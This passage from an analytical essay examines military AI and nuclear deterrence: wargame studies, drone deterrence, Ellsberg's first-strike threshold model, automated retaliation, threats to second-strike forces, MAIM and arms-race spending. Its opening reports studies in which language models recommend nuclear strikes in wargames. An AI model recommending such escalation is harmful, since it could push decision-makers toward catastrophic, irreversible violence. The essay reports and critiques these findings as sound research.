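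*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) offers some support for this view. It reports that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. A game's rules are the same in either language, but the associations in the training texts may differ, and Japanese writing about nuclear weapons comes from the only country to have suffered a nuclear attack.

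The models' training and the game's rules could both contribute to the result. League and Dawson propose running a few hundred games with a single model, varying only the goals and the list of moves. This would be inexpensive and would resolve much of the question. Until someone runs that experiment, Payne's 95 percent is best read as a result about three models in one game.

### Whether people are the greater danger

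Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, thinks this whole line of research is misdirected. He argues that no leader, least of all an authoritarian one, would hand over the most important decision of his life to a machine. Militaries also have little need for AI in nuclear war, he argues, because the targets are large and planners choose most of them in advance. He cites a study of over 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Several nuclear powers have also pledged to keep humans in control of launches.

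Panda and Reddie make a related criticism. They see wargames as a way to study how people judge and argue under pressure, so they think games between language models provide evidence about the models but very little about how humans would fight a nuclear war. Real command also involves advisers, allies, public opinion, and officials who can ask for more information or refuse an order. A model that picks from a list has none of these. League and Dawson add that models may repeat history instead of reasoning, since in their Napoleonic games France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened before.

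Payne agrees that nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions. He defends the research by pointing out that militaries already use AI for intelligence and decision support, where it could influence how officials see a crisis. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defense institute RUSI, likewise predicts that AI will mainly affect how people think about escalation and risk. Even if leaders never delegate the final decision, they may choose among options that a model helped to write, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that people often follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Nobody has yet shown how much a model's recommendation would change what experienced officials decide in a nuclear crisis.

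Singer expects AI to make human mistakes more likely through deception, misjudgment, and speed. His main example of speed is the maneuvering hypersonic missile, which uses AI-enabled guidance to evade sensors and defenses. He estimates that such weapons could cut the time leaders have to verify an attack and respond from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to under ten. Leaders under that much pressure tend to settle on the first idea suggested. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers proposed some of their most dangerous options in the first days and later had time to discard them.

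The example is weaker evidence about AI than Singer suggests, because warning times could be short without it. During the Cold War, a missile fired from a submarine near the coast could already arrive in about ten minutes. But the loop in the strait fits his argument, because conventional weapons that react to each other at machine speed could destroy a fleet or a radar network in the time it takes to brief a president. The president would still make the nuclear decision, but would have to make it within minutes, based on an exchange that nobody had ordered or could yet explain.

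## Whether AI weapons could deter war as nuclear weapons did

Some people who build AI weapons expect them to keep such crises from starting. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, argues that if both sides have formidable AI weapons, neither will risk a war. His company sells these weapons and profits when governments accept his argument, but he may still be right.

### The case for deterrence

An AI weapon could deter an attack even if it were far less destructive than a nuclear bomb. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026) distinguishes threats of punishment, in which a country promises to hurt an attacker, from threats of denial, in which it promises to make the attack fail. Mutually assured destruction depends on punishment, while AI weapons are better suited to denial.

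Suppose a government wants to invade an island and must land its army within two days, before help arrives. The islanders have hidden 20,000 drones in garages, barns and shipping containers, where the invader cannot find them all beforehand. The drones can recognize a ship without a radio link, so jamming will not stop them. If only one drone in 50 hits a ship, the fleet still takes 400 hits. A government that expects this will probably not invade.

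A threat to sink an invasion fleet is also easier to believe than a nuclear threat. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) points out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to risk a Russian counterstrike. A country that threatens only to sink approaching ships has no such problem, so AI weapons might deter some of the wars that nuclear weapons do not. The war in Ukraine gives this argument some support, since drones there have made it hard to gather forces for an assault unseen.

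The argument is weaker if both sides have AI weapons, as Luckey assumes they do, because the invader could send its own drones against the island's radars, harbors and power stations. Denial works only if the weapons help the defender more than the attacker, and if the attacker knows it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that two countries could go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning. Under MAD, by contrast, even a government sure of winning would expect to lose its cities.

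In the 1950s many people believed that war was nearly obsolete simply because both superpowers had nuclear weapons. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, compared the two countries to scorpions in a bottle. In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter challenged this belief, which he attributed to Winston Churchill, Henry Kissinger and George Kennan, among others. He thought a Soviet surprise attack might destroy so many American weapons that American retaliation would hurt the Soviet Union less than its past wars had. His objection applies equally to two arsenals of AI weapons.

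### What MAD needed besides weapons

MAD depended on damage that no government could accept, forces that would survive a first strike, capabilities the rival could see, an attacker the victim could identify, and leaders who could hold back.

AI weapons fall furthest short of nuclear weapons in the damage they can do. If each of the 9 million drones Ukraine planned to buy in 2026 carried 2 kilograms of explosive, together they would carry 18,000 tons, only slightly more than the Hiroshima bomb's yield of roughly 15,000 tons of TNT. Drones can be aimed precisely, so they do far more military damage per kilogram, but a country cannot use them to threaten to destroy another in an afternoon. Governments have also shown that they will accept damage on this scale. Russia has absorbed enormous losses in Ukraine, in what Schwartz and Horowitz call arguably a war of choice. AI might someday help design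 much worse weapons, such as new diseases, but the deterrent would then be the disease rather than the AI.

AI weapons do much better on survival, because small drones are cheap to scatter and easy to hide. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, gave an example on Rodriguez's podcast, 80,000 Hours: Ukraine smuggled weapons deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields. But the example also shows that drones can threaten the other side's forces, since aircraft parked in the open are easy targets for a surprise attack. A drone force can also outlast the trucks, launch crews and factories it depends on, and without those the island's 20,000 drones would be much less useful.

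Rivals also can't easily see what AI weapons can do. In 1949, filters on American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet nuclear test. The Modern War Institute at West Point notes that some senior American officials still did not believe the evidence, and it expects no equivalent of the filters for very advanced AI. A drone's software is just as hard to observe, which would also make a treaty hard to verify. Demonstrating the software in a realistic exercise might impress a rival, but it would help that rival design decoys against it. A country that wants AI weapons to deter may therefore have to choose between showing what they can do and keeping them effective.

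The victim also has to know whom to punish. A large missile gives off a flare that infrared satellites can see, and its path leads back to a launch site. A drone that takes off from a rented truck a few kilometers from its target could belong to almost anyone. If an attacker thinks the victim has only a 40 percent chance of identifying it, the damage it expects from retaliation is 60 percent lower than if identification were certain, however good the victim's weapons are. The OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) lists misattribution among the ways AI might make crises less stable.

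Leaders can hold back only if they control their forces and have time to decide, and the loop in the strait would take away both. In RAND's wargame, crewed forces also appeared to deter better than uncrewed ones. Governments may be more willing to start a fight when only machines are at risk.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting could hit sites connected with nuclear weapons and provoke a nuclear reply. It says India made such an attack in its 2025 war with Pakistan, but does not name the weapon or the site. Pakistan did not reply with nuclear weapons. If the account is right, nuclear deterrence prevented a nuclear war, but neither it nor the drones on both sides kept two nuclear powers from fighting.

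### When striking first looks safer

Whether forces can survive a first strike affects how leaders act when they fear an attack. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), Daniel Ellsberg, then at RAND, worked out how sure a leader would have to be that the enemy was about to attack before striking first looked like the better choice. His model needs only a few numbers.

Count peace as a loss of zero. Let *a* be a country's loss if it strikes first, mostly from retaliation, and let *b* be its loss if the rival strikes first. Let *p* be the chance that the rival will strike. A leader who strikes first loses *a*. A leader who waits loses *b* if the rival strikes and nothing if it does not, so waiting costs *p* × *b* on average. Striking first looks better when

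*p* × *b* > *a*, or *p* > *a*/*b*.

Ellsberg called this threshold the "critical risk." Suppose *b* is 100. If most of the rival's weapons would survive a first strike, *a* might be 95, and a leader would have to be more than 95 percent sure of an attack before striking. If a first strike would destroy most of those weapons, *a* might be 30, and being just over 30 percent sure would be enough. The leader prefers peace in both cases, but in the second a false alarm could start a war.

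Fear of attack can also grow as each side reacts to the other's fear. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether this "multiplier" effect could increase a small chance of attack. For example, suppose each government sees a 10 percent chance that the other will attack for reasons of its own, and each percentage point of fear on one side adds 0.7 points on the other. Each government's estimate rises from 10 percent to 17, then to about 22, and settles at about 33 percent. This is harmless if both sides' thresholds for attacking are 95 percent, but it leads to war if they are 30. Ellsberg likewise thought this interaction mattered most when both thresholds were low.

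AI could raise or lower the threshold. The table starts from a country with *a* = 60 and *b* = 100, and all its numbers are invented.

| Change | *a* | *b* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| The rival scatters its drones, so more of them survive a first strike | 90 | 100 | 90% |
| The country's own swarms can destroy most of the rival's launchers | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| Better warning lets the country shelter people and aircraft before an attack | 60 | 75 | 80% |
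| Better defenses stop the same amount of damage in either case | 40 | 80 | 50% |
| The rival adds powerful weapons that a first strike would easily destroy | 62 | 140 | 44% |

Defenses make a country safer if war comes, but they also make it more willing to start one, because they work better against a weakened enemy's retaliation than against a full first strike.

The last row follows Ellsberg's own example, a plan to place American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. Soviet missiles and bombers could have destroyed them without warning, so they would have added little to an American reply but a great deal to an American first strike. This would have lowered the Soviet threshold, and weapons the United States bought for deterrence would have given Moscow a reason to attack early. A drone force that sits at a few known bases, or depends on one control center, would have the same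 effect. Whether AI weapons deter therefore depends less on how powerful they are than on where their owners base them and how they control them.

Ellsberg thought his model could help people ask useful questions but not give them answers. It includes only two choices, an all-out strike or waiting, though most crises offer many others. It also assumes that a country loses nothing if neither side strikes. If a country is slowly losing a smaller war, and expects to lose *c* even if nobody launches an all-out strike, the threshold becomes (*a* − *c*) / (*b* − *c*). With *a* at 95 and *c* at 20, the threshold barely changes, from 95 to 94 percent, but with *a* at 30 it falls from 30 to 12.5 percent. A government that is already losing therefore has more reason to strike first, especially if its rival is vulnerable.

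The model also assumes that leaders know *a* and *b*. AI makes both harder to estimate, since nobody knows how a rival's software will perform until it is used in combat. The model further assumes that a leader decides whether to attack. If weapons can open fire on their own, *p* has to include the chance that the rival's software will start a war its government does not want. A leader who completely trusts the other side's intentions might still fear an attack.

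### Handing the threat to a machine

Automation might also help deterrence by making threats more believable. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer does something similar, because the computer's decision would not depend on whether the launch was suicidal.

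The Soviet Union built part of such a system. Dead Hand, also called Perimeter, was meant to guarantee retaliation. It used radiation, earthquake and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it then found no working link to the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker, who still had to decide whether to use it. In 2022, according to the Modern War Institute, North Korea announced that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) recounts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin's argument that the United States needs its own dead hand.

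Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes nuclear threats work better. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version Putin keeps control of the launch, and in the other AI will launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detect a NATO attack. Both versions state that British and American intelligence has confirmed the order.

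| Participants | Was the automated threat more believable? | Did it reduce support for defying Putin? | Did it make an accident seem more likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 UK citizens, September 2023 | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | Yes, by over 13 points |
| About 1,060 UK citizens, February 2024 | Yes | Not significantly | Yes |
| 117 members of the UK Parliament, October 2024 | No, about 39 percent in both versions | Yes, by about 9 points | No |

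In the first experiment, 20 percent of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 percent for the ordinary one. But between 42 and 47 percent still wanted NATO to use force, so both threats were far from decisive. The effect on support was weaker in the second experiment, possibly because it dropped a sentence stating that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision.

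The results from Parliament are the most relevant, because legislators are closer to real decisions, but they are also the oddest. Fewer legislators wanted to defy the automated threat, even though they did not find it any more believable, which is how automation was supposed to work. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the legislators may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, or may have thought it would be easier to explain backing down to voters. The effect was nine points, or about ten of the 117 legislators. Each legislator also saw both versions, which made the contrast between them obvious.

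The experiments are moderate evidence that automation can strengthen a nuclear threat, but much weaker evidence that it would do so in a real crisis, when an opponent could not be sure that the machine was switched on. A government has good reason to claim that it has given up control while secretly keeping it. The threat in the experiments also protected a conquest. Automation would help an aggressor keep what it had taken as readily as it would help a defender prevent the attack, so more believable threats would not necessarily mean fewer wars.

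The effect is probably smaller for AI weapons without nuclear warheads. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that it might carry over to conventional threats, but they did not test this. Automation makes retaliation more certain but no more damaging. Certain retaliation may not deter a rival that can tolerate the damage a swarm would do.

If retaliation is automated, a false alarm can also trigger it. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an incoming American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be a computer error and did not pass the warning on as genuine. A system designed to launch without human approval would have had no one to make that judgment, and no government has real data on nuclear attacks with which to train an AI to make it.

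### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

AI could also weaken existing nuclear deterrence if it allowed one country to block another's retaliation. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told 80,000 Hours that a country could try to do this by destroying all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, disabling the networks that carry the order to launch, or stopping the missiles in flight.

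Submarines are the hardest target. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellite radar that picks up wakes on the surface. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) adds that satellites with lasers could spot submarines down to 200 meters in clear weather, and that underwater drones could follow them. But water blocks radar, shipping is making the oceans noisier, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. The defender could also use AI, for instance in underwater drones that imitate a submarine's signature.

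An attacker would have to find and sink every submarine, because a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads. If a rival has ten at sea and the attacker has an independent 95 percent chance of finding and sinking each, it will sink all ten only about 60 percent of the time. Even with a 99 percent chance for each, it would miss at least one about one time in ten.

Mobile launchers, the missile trucks that Russia and China use, are probably more exposed. Many have appeared in public parades, so engineers have pictures for training a detector, and AI could greatly reduce the area that an attacker has to search and bomb. But a country can take simple countermeasures, such as hanging netting over its roads, building decoys or driving its trucks faster. An attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers would have only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all.

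**Command networks** are the hardest to assess, because AI is already good at finding software flaws. Lalwani counts more than 150 separate systems in the American network. Goldstein and Salib argue that the weapons are old technology that nobody can hack directly, though the systems that transmit launch orders might be vulnerable. Some command bunkers are 700 meters underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation if the commander concludes that Britain has been destroyed. An attacker also could not rehearse an attack, because testing its software on the real network might look like the start of a war.

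**Missile defense** has so far been at a disadvantage because missiles and decoys cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them. Winter-Levy cited an American proposal to spend around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Pimpale thinks AI could give defenders the advantage by the mid-2030s. He expects it to cut the leading country's cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by automating engineering and office work.

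His own figures suggest that this would be difficult. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, and the defender gains the advantage once interceptors cost $100,000, a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut would only make the two equal in cost, before counting decoys. He also uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, where research and administration make up about half to two-thirds of spending. If AI made all of that work free, costs would fall to between a third and a half of their present level. To reach a tenth, the cost of building and launching the rockets would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale argues, plausibly, that components would become cheaper too, but much of the saving would then have to come from physical production.

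The pace of technical progress is a more serious worry. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), construction of the first of America's new Columbia-class submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is to serve until late in the century. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. The field would then make a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of the twelve submarines was first deployed. OpenAI has an interest in presenting AI as strategically decisive, and the tenfold figure is an assumption rather than a forecast. But AI is already speeding up research, and navies plan decades ahead.

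Even if the discovery came faster, a country would still have to build the sensors, put them in the ocean and learn whether they work, while its rival watched and responded. The Cold War record is somewhat reassuring. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because they had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic, but it was never good enough to destroy them all at once. Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that deterrence will probably hold unless AI advances too fast for a rival to respond. Lalwani also doubts that a president would simply believe an AI system that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

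Even so, a country can become dangerous without being certain of success. Suppose a disarming strike would work nine times in ten, and failure would be as bad as suffering a first strike, a loss of 100. Then *a* averages 10, and the threshold falls to 10 percent. The one-in-ten chance of losing everything would still deter almost any leader in quiet times, when nobody expects an attack, but it might not in a bad crisis. This may be why the Modern War Institute finds that uncertainty about the nuclear balance can either restrain a first strike or encourage dangerous behavior.

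The country that fears a disarming strike may be the greater danger. It could give more officers the authority to launch, fire as soon as its sensors report an attack, or build a dead hand. Each step would protect its ability to retaliate but make accidental war more likely. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* concludes that the more governments trust their second-strike forces, the less likely they are to take such risks with AI. An exaggerated claim that AI will soon expose every submarine could therefore do harm, because a government that believed it might automate its launch decisions.

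### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name is modeled on MAD, but the proposal concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, rather than battlefield weapons. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the idea that a superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance, and that this threat could discourage both countries from seeking that dominance. The sabotage might range from a hidden cyberattack to bombing a data center.

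MAIM works very differently from MAD because the sabotage comes before the rival has attacked anyone and is mild enough that a government might really do it. The damage may also be temporary, since a country can restart a training run or rebuild a data center. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count preventive war among the main risks of an AI race, because a government that expects a rival's AI to dominate it has a reason to attack while it still can.

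The threat also requires each side to know how far the other has come. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* argues that the plan is unlikely to be effective or stable in its original form, which assumes that rivals can watch for a particular level of progress and interrupt it in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also raises the difficulty of observing a rival's progress. Pimpale adds that sabotage works only if it comes early, since a rival with a large enough lead will already have trained the AI that matters.

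The temptation to sabotage a rival depends on how AI improves. Pruet and colleagues describe two countries, one of which is permanently behind. If AI's benefits arrive gradually, the weaker country loses more by attacking than by waiting. If a sudden jump would give its rival a decisive advantage, the weaker country has a much stronger reason to attack before the jump, but it would have to decide without knowing whether one was coming.

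## Where the AI buildup resembles the nuclear arms race and where it differs

In an interview with Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, Paul Scharre said that military AI was "clearly not an arms race" as scholars define the term. He explained that they use it for above-normal defense spending driven by competition between two countries, as in the Cold War nuclear buildup or the battleship building of the early twentieth century. The Times headline and plans to sabotage a rival's AI both presuppose an arms race.

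Outsiders can easily find evidence that states see each other as rivals and that their leaders fear falling behind. It is harder to establish whether each side's spending or forces rise in response to the other's. If they don't, several countries may only be buying the same useful thing at the same time, as armies once did with radios.

Suppose each of two countries would spend $20 billion a year on drones if it had no rival, and adds *r* dollars for every dollar the other spends. Each then ends up spending

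20 / (1 − *r*) billion dollars.

If *r* is 0.1, each spends about $22 billion, nearly all of it for its own reasons, and one country's restraint would barely affect the other's spending. If *r* is 0.8, each spends $100 billion, and $80 billion of that comes from the race. Nobody can observe *r* directly or infer it just from seeing both budgets rise.

### What the United States spends

The Pentagon sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, about 1.3 percent of its budget that year. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the $1.5 trillion request for fiscal 2027 is 42 percent larger than the current year's budget, which implies a current budget of about $1.06 trillion.

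Scharre relied on a similar number, a Bloomberg estimate from a couple of years earlier that AI made up about 1 percent of Pentagon spending. He concluded that AI was "not even a priority," whatever senior officials said, and that the real priority was the F-35 fighter. He sees a contest to adopt AI instead. The United States and China can both get roughly the same technology, so he thinks the advantage will go to whichever military first works out how to use it.

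Scharre spoke six months before the Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for autonomy, which is 3.6 percent of the 2027 budget request. If spending on autonomy had grown only as fast as the whole budget, the request would have been $19 billion. Some of the difference probably comes from regrouping existing programs. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the money covers "all unmanned efforts," including maintenance and training, and that the request brings them under coordinated oversight for the first time. Regrouping may also explain part of the 240-fold rise for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which appears to be taking in work that other offices used to fund.

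A share of the budget is a poor measure of a race in cheap weapons. If a small drone costs $5,000, 300,000 of them cost $1.5 billion, or 0.1% of the budget request. Spending on software is even harder to find. Scharre said the Pentagon had no good answer to how much it spends on AI, and in November it failed its ninth audit, according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

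Congress may not provide the money. The administration wanted $350 billion of its $1.5 trillion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority of the Senate pass a budget bill. Most of the drone money apparently depended on it, since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still seeking $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems that way in October (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). After the November elections, McDougall (2026) judged in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* that a reconciliation bill was probably no longer an option. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen." Senate appropriators have moved nearly $69 billion of the administration's list into their regular spending bill, with drones, missile defense and munitions among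 their priorities, but it is unclear how much of that would go to drones.

The Pentagon could also pay for drones by giving up other weapons. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, raised this possibility in June, according to *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026). The United States could then field far more autonomous weapons without raising its defense spending. Under Scharre's definition, that would not count as an arms race, though a rival facing the drones would probably call it one.

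### Whether the rivals are reacting to each other

Neither China nor Russia is known to publish what it spends on autonomous weapons, and much of the relevant buying is secret. Budgets therefore cannot be compared directly, and evidence that one country is responding to another has to come from what officials say and what armies request.

American officials cited Ukraine as a reason for their budget request. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the budget, told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon needed to learn from Ukraine's ability to fight drones with drones "at cost and scale." That lesson would be a reason to want more drones even if China bought none. But the Times's sources also said officials told companies to hurry after seeing the Beijing parade, which is a response to a rival.

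China's army is reacting to American power. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) found that the army repeatedly asked companies for AI that could detect American ships and submarines or counter American satellites. The United States has had fleets and satellites for decades, so these requests show China using AI to respond to older American strengths, not matching American purchases of AI.

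The United States and China both plainly fear falling behind. In January 2026, Hegseth announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance," according to Peter Quaranto's essay for the Kroc Institute, a peace research center at the University of Notre Dame. CSET studied articles that Chinese defense scholars published between 2020 and 2022 and found that the scholars saw AI as a unique chance to catch up with the American military or pass it. Fear can also grow faster than the weapons do. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) thinks press reports almost certainly exaggerated AI's importance in the Iran war and almost certainly frightened America's adversaries anyway.

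Quaranto writes that the United States, China and others are racing, and that the race is adding to record military spending. He may be right, but the wars in Ukraine and Iran also raised that spending. Russia and Ukraine are the clearest case of rivals answering each other's moves, since jamming led to drones that finish an attack without a radio link. But they are at war, and the nuclear comparison is about a peacetime arms race. Between the United States and China, *r* is probably above zero, but nobody has shown that it is large.

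### Whether the United States is behind

Probasco, whom the Times reporters also consulted, and her colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related procurement notices that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. The notices are better evidence of what the military wants than the parade in Beijing, which was weak evidence about software, or the officials' alarm, which covered only one kind of drone. The researchers used keywords and a language model to pick the notices out of a larger set, had the model translate them, then read many of them themselves, checking the Chinese originals.

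Most of the Chinese army's notices had small budgets, and many gave companies only three to six months to deliver. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Others were for software to help officers make decisions, which appeals to Chinese leaders partly because they do not trust their officers' judgment. Probasco and colleagues see the short deadlines as a sign that the army is experimenting, and as a reason for the Pentagon to buy faster too.

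The study does not establish that China is ahead. A notice shows what an army wants, but the researchers could not tell whether any projects worked or whether troops adopted the results. They had no access to classified contracts and found no requests for major weapons systems. They set aside most notices about robots and autonomous vehicles for later reports, so the study has little evidence on combat drones, the subject of the officials' complaint. Some notices are for advanced chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD, which points to Chinese weaknesses.

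China's clearest advantage is in manufacturing. Charles Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, writes that Chinese companies will probably make 8 to 15 million drones this year and that Ukraine expects to make 10 million, while the Pentagon's plan from December 2025 aims for 300,000 by 2027. Chinese factories would make that many in one to two weeks. However, Ferguson's link for the Chinese figure leads to statistics about DJI, which is best known for camera drones, so much of that output is probably civilian. He is also a technology investor with money in Nvidia and many AI start-ups, so he may profit if governments follow his advice to spend heavily.

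Civilian factories could switch to making weapons in a long war, when both sides would be losing thousands of drones a day. They would matter less at the start of a war over Taiwan, because a typical small quadcopter cannot fly the roughly 100 miles from the mainland. Larger drones can, but their numbers are less well known.

The United States leads in other resources for military AI. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that the country has a massive advantage in computing power and a strong one in talent, because many of the best Chinese scientists move there. China has not fought a war since 1979, and Charles Ferguson considers it severely short of combat data for training AI. Scharre doubted that a lead of six to twelve months in AI models mattered to an American military that was five or even ten years behind in using them. His estimate of that delay may still be about right for drones, but it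 already looks too long for software, since American forces were using Claude with Maven in Iran a few months after he spoke.

Even if the officials are right that Russia leads in drone factories, it does not lead in AI. A country can lead in making airframes and still depend on others for the computers inside them. Charles Ferguson ranks Russia last among the major powers in AI, from chips to models, partly because about a million people, including many of its best engineers, left within months of the invasion of Ukraine.

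### A general-purpose technology and the weapons made from it

A deeper objection to the nuclear comparison is that AI is not a weapon. Michael Horowitz, whose experiments on automation bias and automated nuclear threats were described earlier, makes this objection in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published in AI Frontiers. He calls AI a general-purpose technology, one used across a whole economy, like electricity, and sees three differences between it and nuclear technology.

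AI has many more uses than nuclear technology. The atom's most important political use is the bomb, and nuclear power provides less than 10 percent of the world's energy. Most AI will probably be commercial, and much military AI will help people make decisions without firing weapons.

AI is also harder to keep from others. A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which few countries can get. The nearest equivalent for AI is advanced chips, whose production is dominated by a handful of companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. But smugglers have reportedly taken many of these chips into China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and anyone can copy a trained model once its developer releases it.

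Finally, a slightly better AI system is only slightly more useful, whereas even one old, crude nuclear weapon changes how other countries treat its owner. Horowitz allows that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage, but he considers the idea unproven.

NIPP (2026), an American defense institute, similarly argues that the AI plans Washington and Beijing published in July 2025 share a "category error," because they treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors could count and cap. In its view, the real competition is over chips, the factories that make them, and talent.

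The argument is a good reason not to treat all of AI as an arms race, but countries can still race to build particular weapons from a general-purpose technology. Steam powered factories and railways, but also the battleships that Scharre gives as an example of a real arms race. Two countries could likewise compete to build the largest drone swarms while their hospitals and banks used similar software.

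Governments may fund a technology's military uses first, even when it has many others. As Niall Ferguson points out, scientists recognized the possibility of nuclear weapons and nuclear power at about the same time, but governments built the bomb first, in little more than five years, and a nuclear power station took until 1951. He also notes that the world has about 12,300 nuclear warheads and only 436 working reactors, though the two counts are not really comparable, since one reactor can power a large city for decades.

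Because "AI" can mean either a drone or the model behind a chatbot, the table compares each with nuclear weapons separately.

| | Nuclear weapons | Small AI drones | Leading AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical bottleneck | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Batteries and cheap electronics, often Chinese | Advanced chips, mostly made in Taiwan |
| Cost of entry | A large state program | About $100 for an onboard computer, plus the drone | Billions of dollars to build one, little to copy an open one |
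| Makers | Governments and their contractors | Hundreds of companies | A few private companies |
| Destructive power | One can destroy a city | One can destroy a vehicle | None without a weapon or network to act through |
| What rivals can see | Tests, launchers and reactors | The aircraft, but not its software | Data centers, but not what a model can do |
| End state | A stalemate once both sides could retaliate | None so far | Unknown |

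The low cost of entry helps weaker countries, at least for now. Scharre told Rodriguez that Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on drone boats and used them to sink or damage Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. Charles Ferguson believes this advantage will not last. He expects huge drone forces controlled by AI in large data centers to replace today's improvised ones, much as a few giant companies took over the internet. If he is right, keeping up with the leaders will become expensive even if entry stays cheap, and the race will look more like the nuclear one.

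Because software is hard to observe, rivals will struggle to judge who is ahead. They cannot rely on tests and quantities, which Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* names as the traditional basis of arms control. Planners who cannot see a rival's software tend to assume it is good, which could push spending up even when neither side has gained anything.

The most important difference may be that the AI buildup has no point at which a country has enough weapons. Once McNamara had calculated that 400 warheads would destroy half of Soviet industry, he could argue that several hundred more would add little. No such number exists for drones, because each one can destroy another truck, and the other side's countermeasures keep reducing the value of drones already in storage. Moratto (2026), in *Why the nuclear analogy is wrong for artificial intelligence*, likewise does not expect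 a balance of power to produce a "plateau". Countries could still stop racing because they ran out of money or agreed on limits, but they would have less military reason to stop than nuclear powers did.

### Companies that can refuse

In the 1940s the American government owned the bombs and decided who could have them. Today private companies build the leading AI models, and they spend far more on AI than the military does. Niall Ferguson assumes that four American technology companies will invest between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over five years. That would be 15 to 34 times as much per year as the Pentagon's budget request for autonomy, although most of it is for commercial use.

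Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance tested how much power a company gains by supplying AI to the military. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a serious penalty for a company that wants government business, but the military was also relying on Claude. The Financial Times, which Niall Ferguson quotes, reported that Claude and Maven formed a live dashboard for operations in Iran, and that Maven had more than 20,000 users by May 2025.

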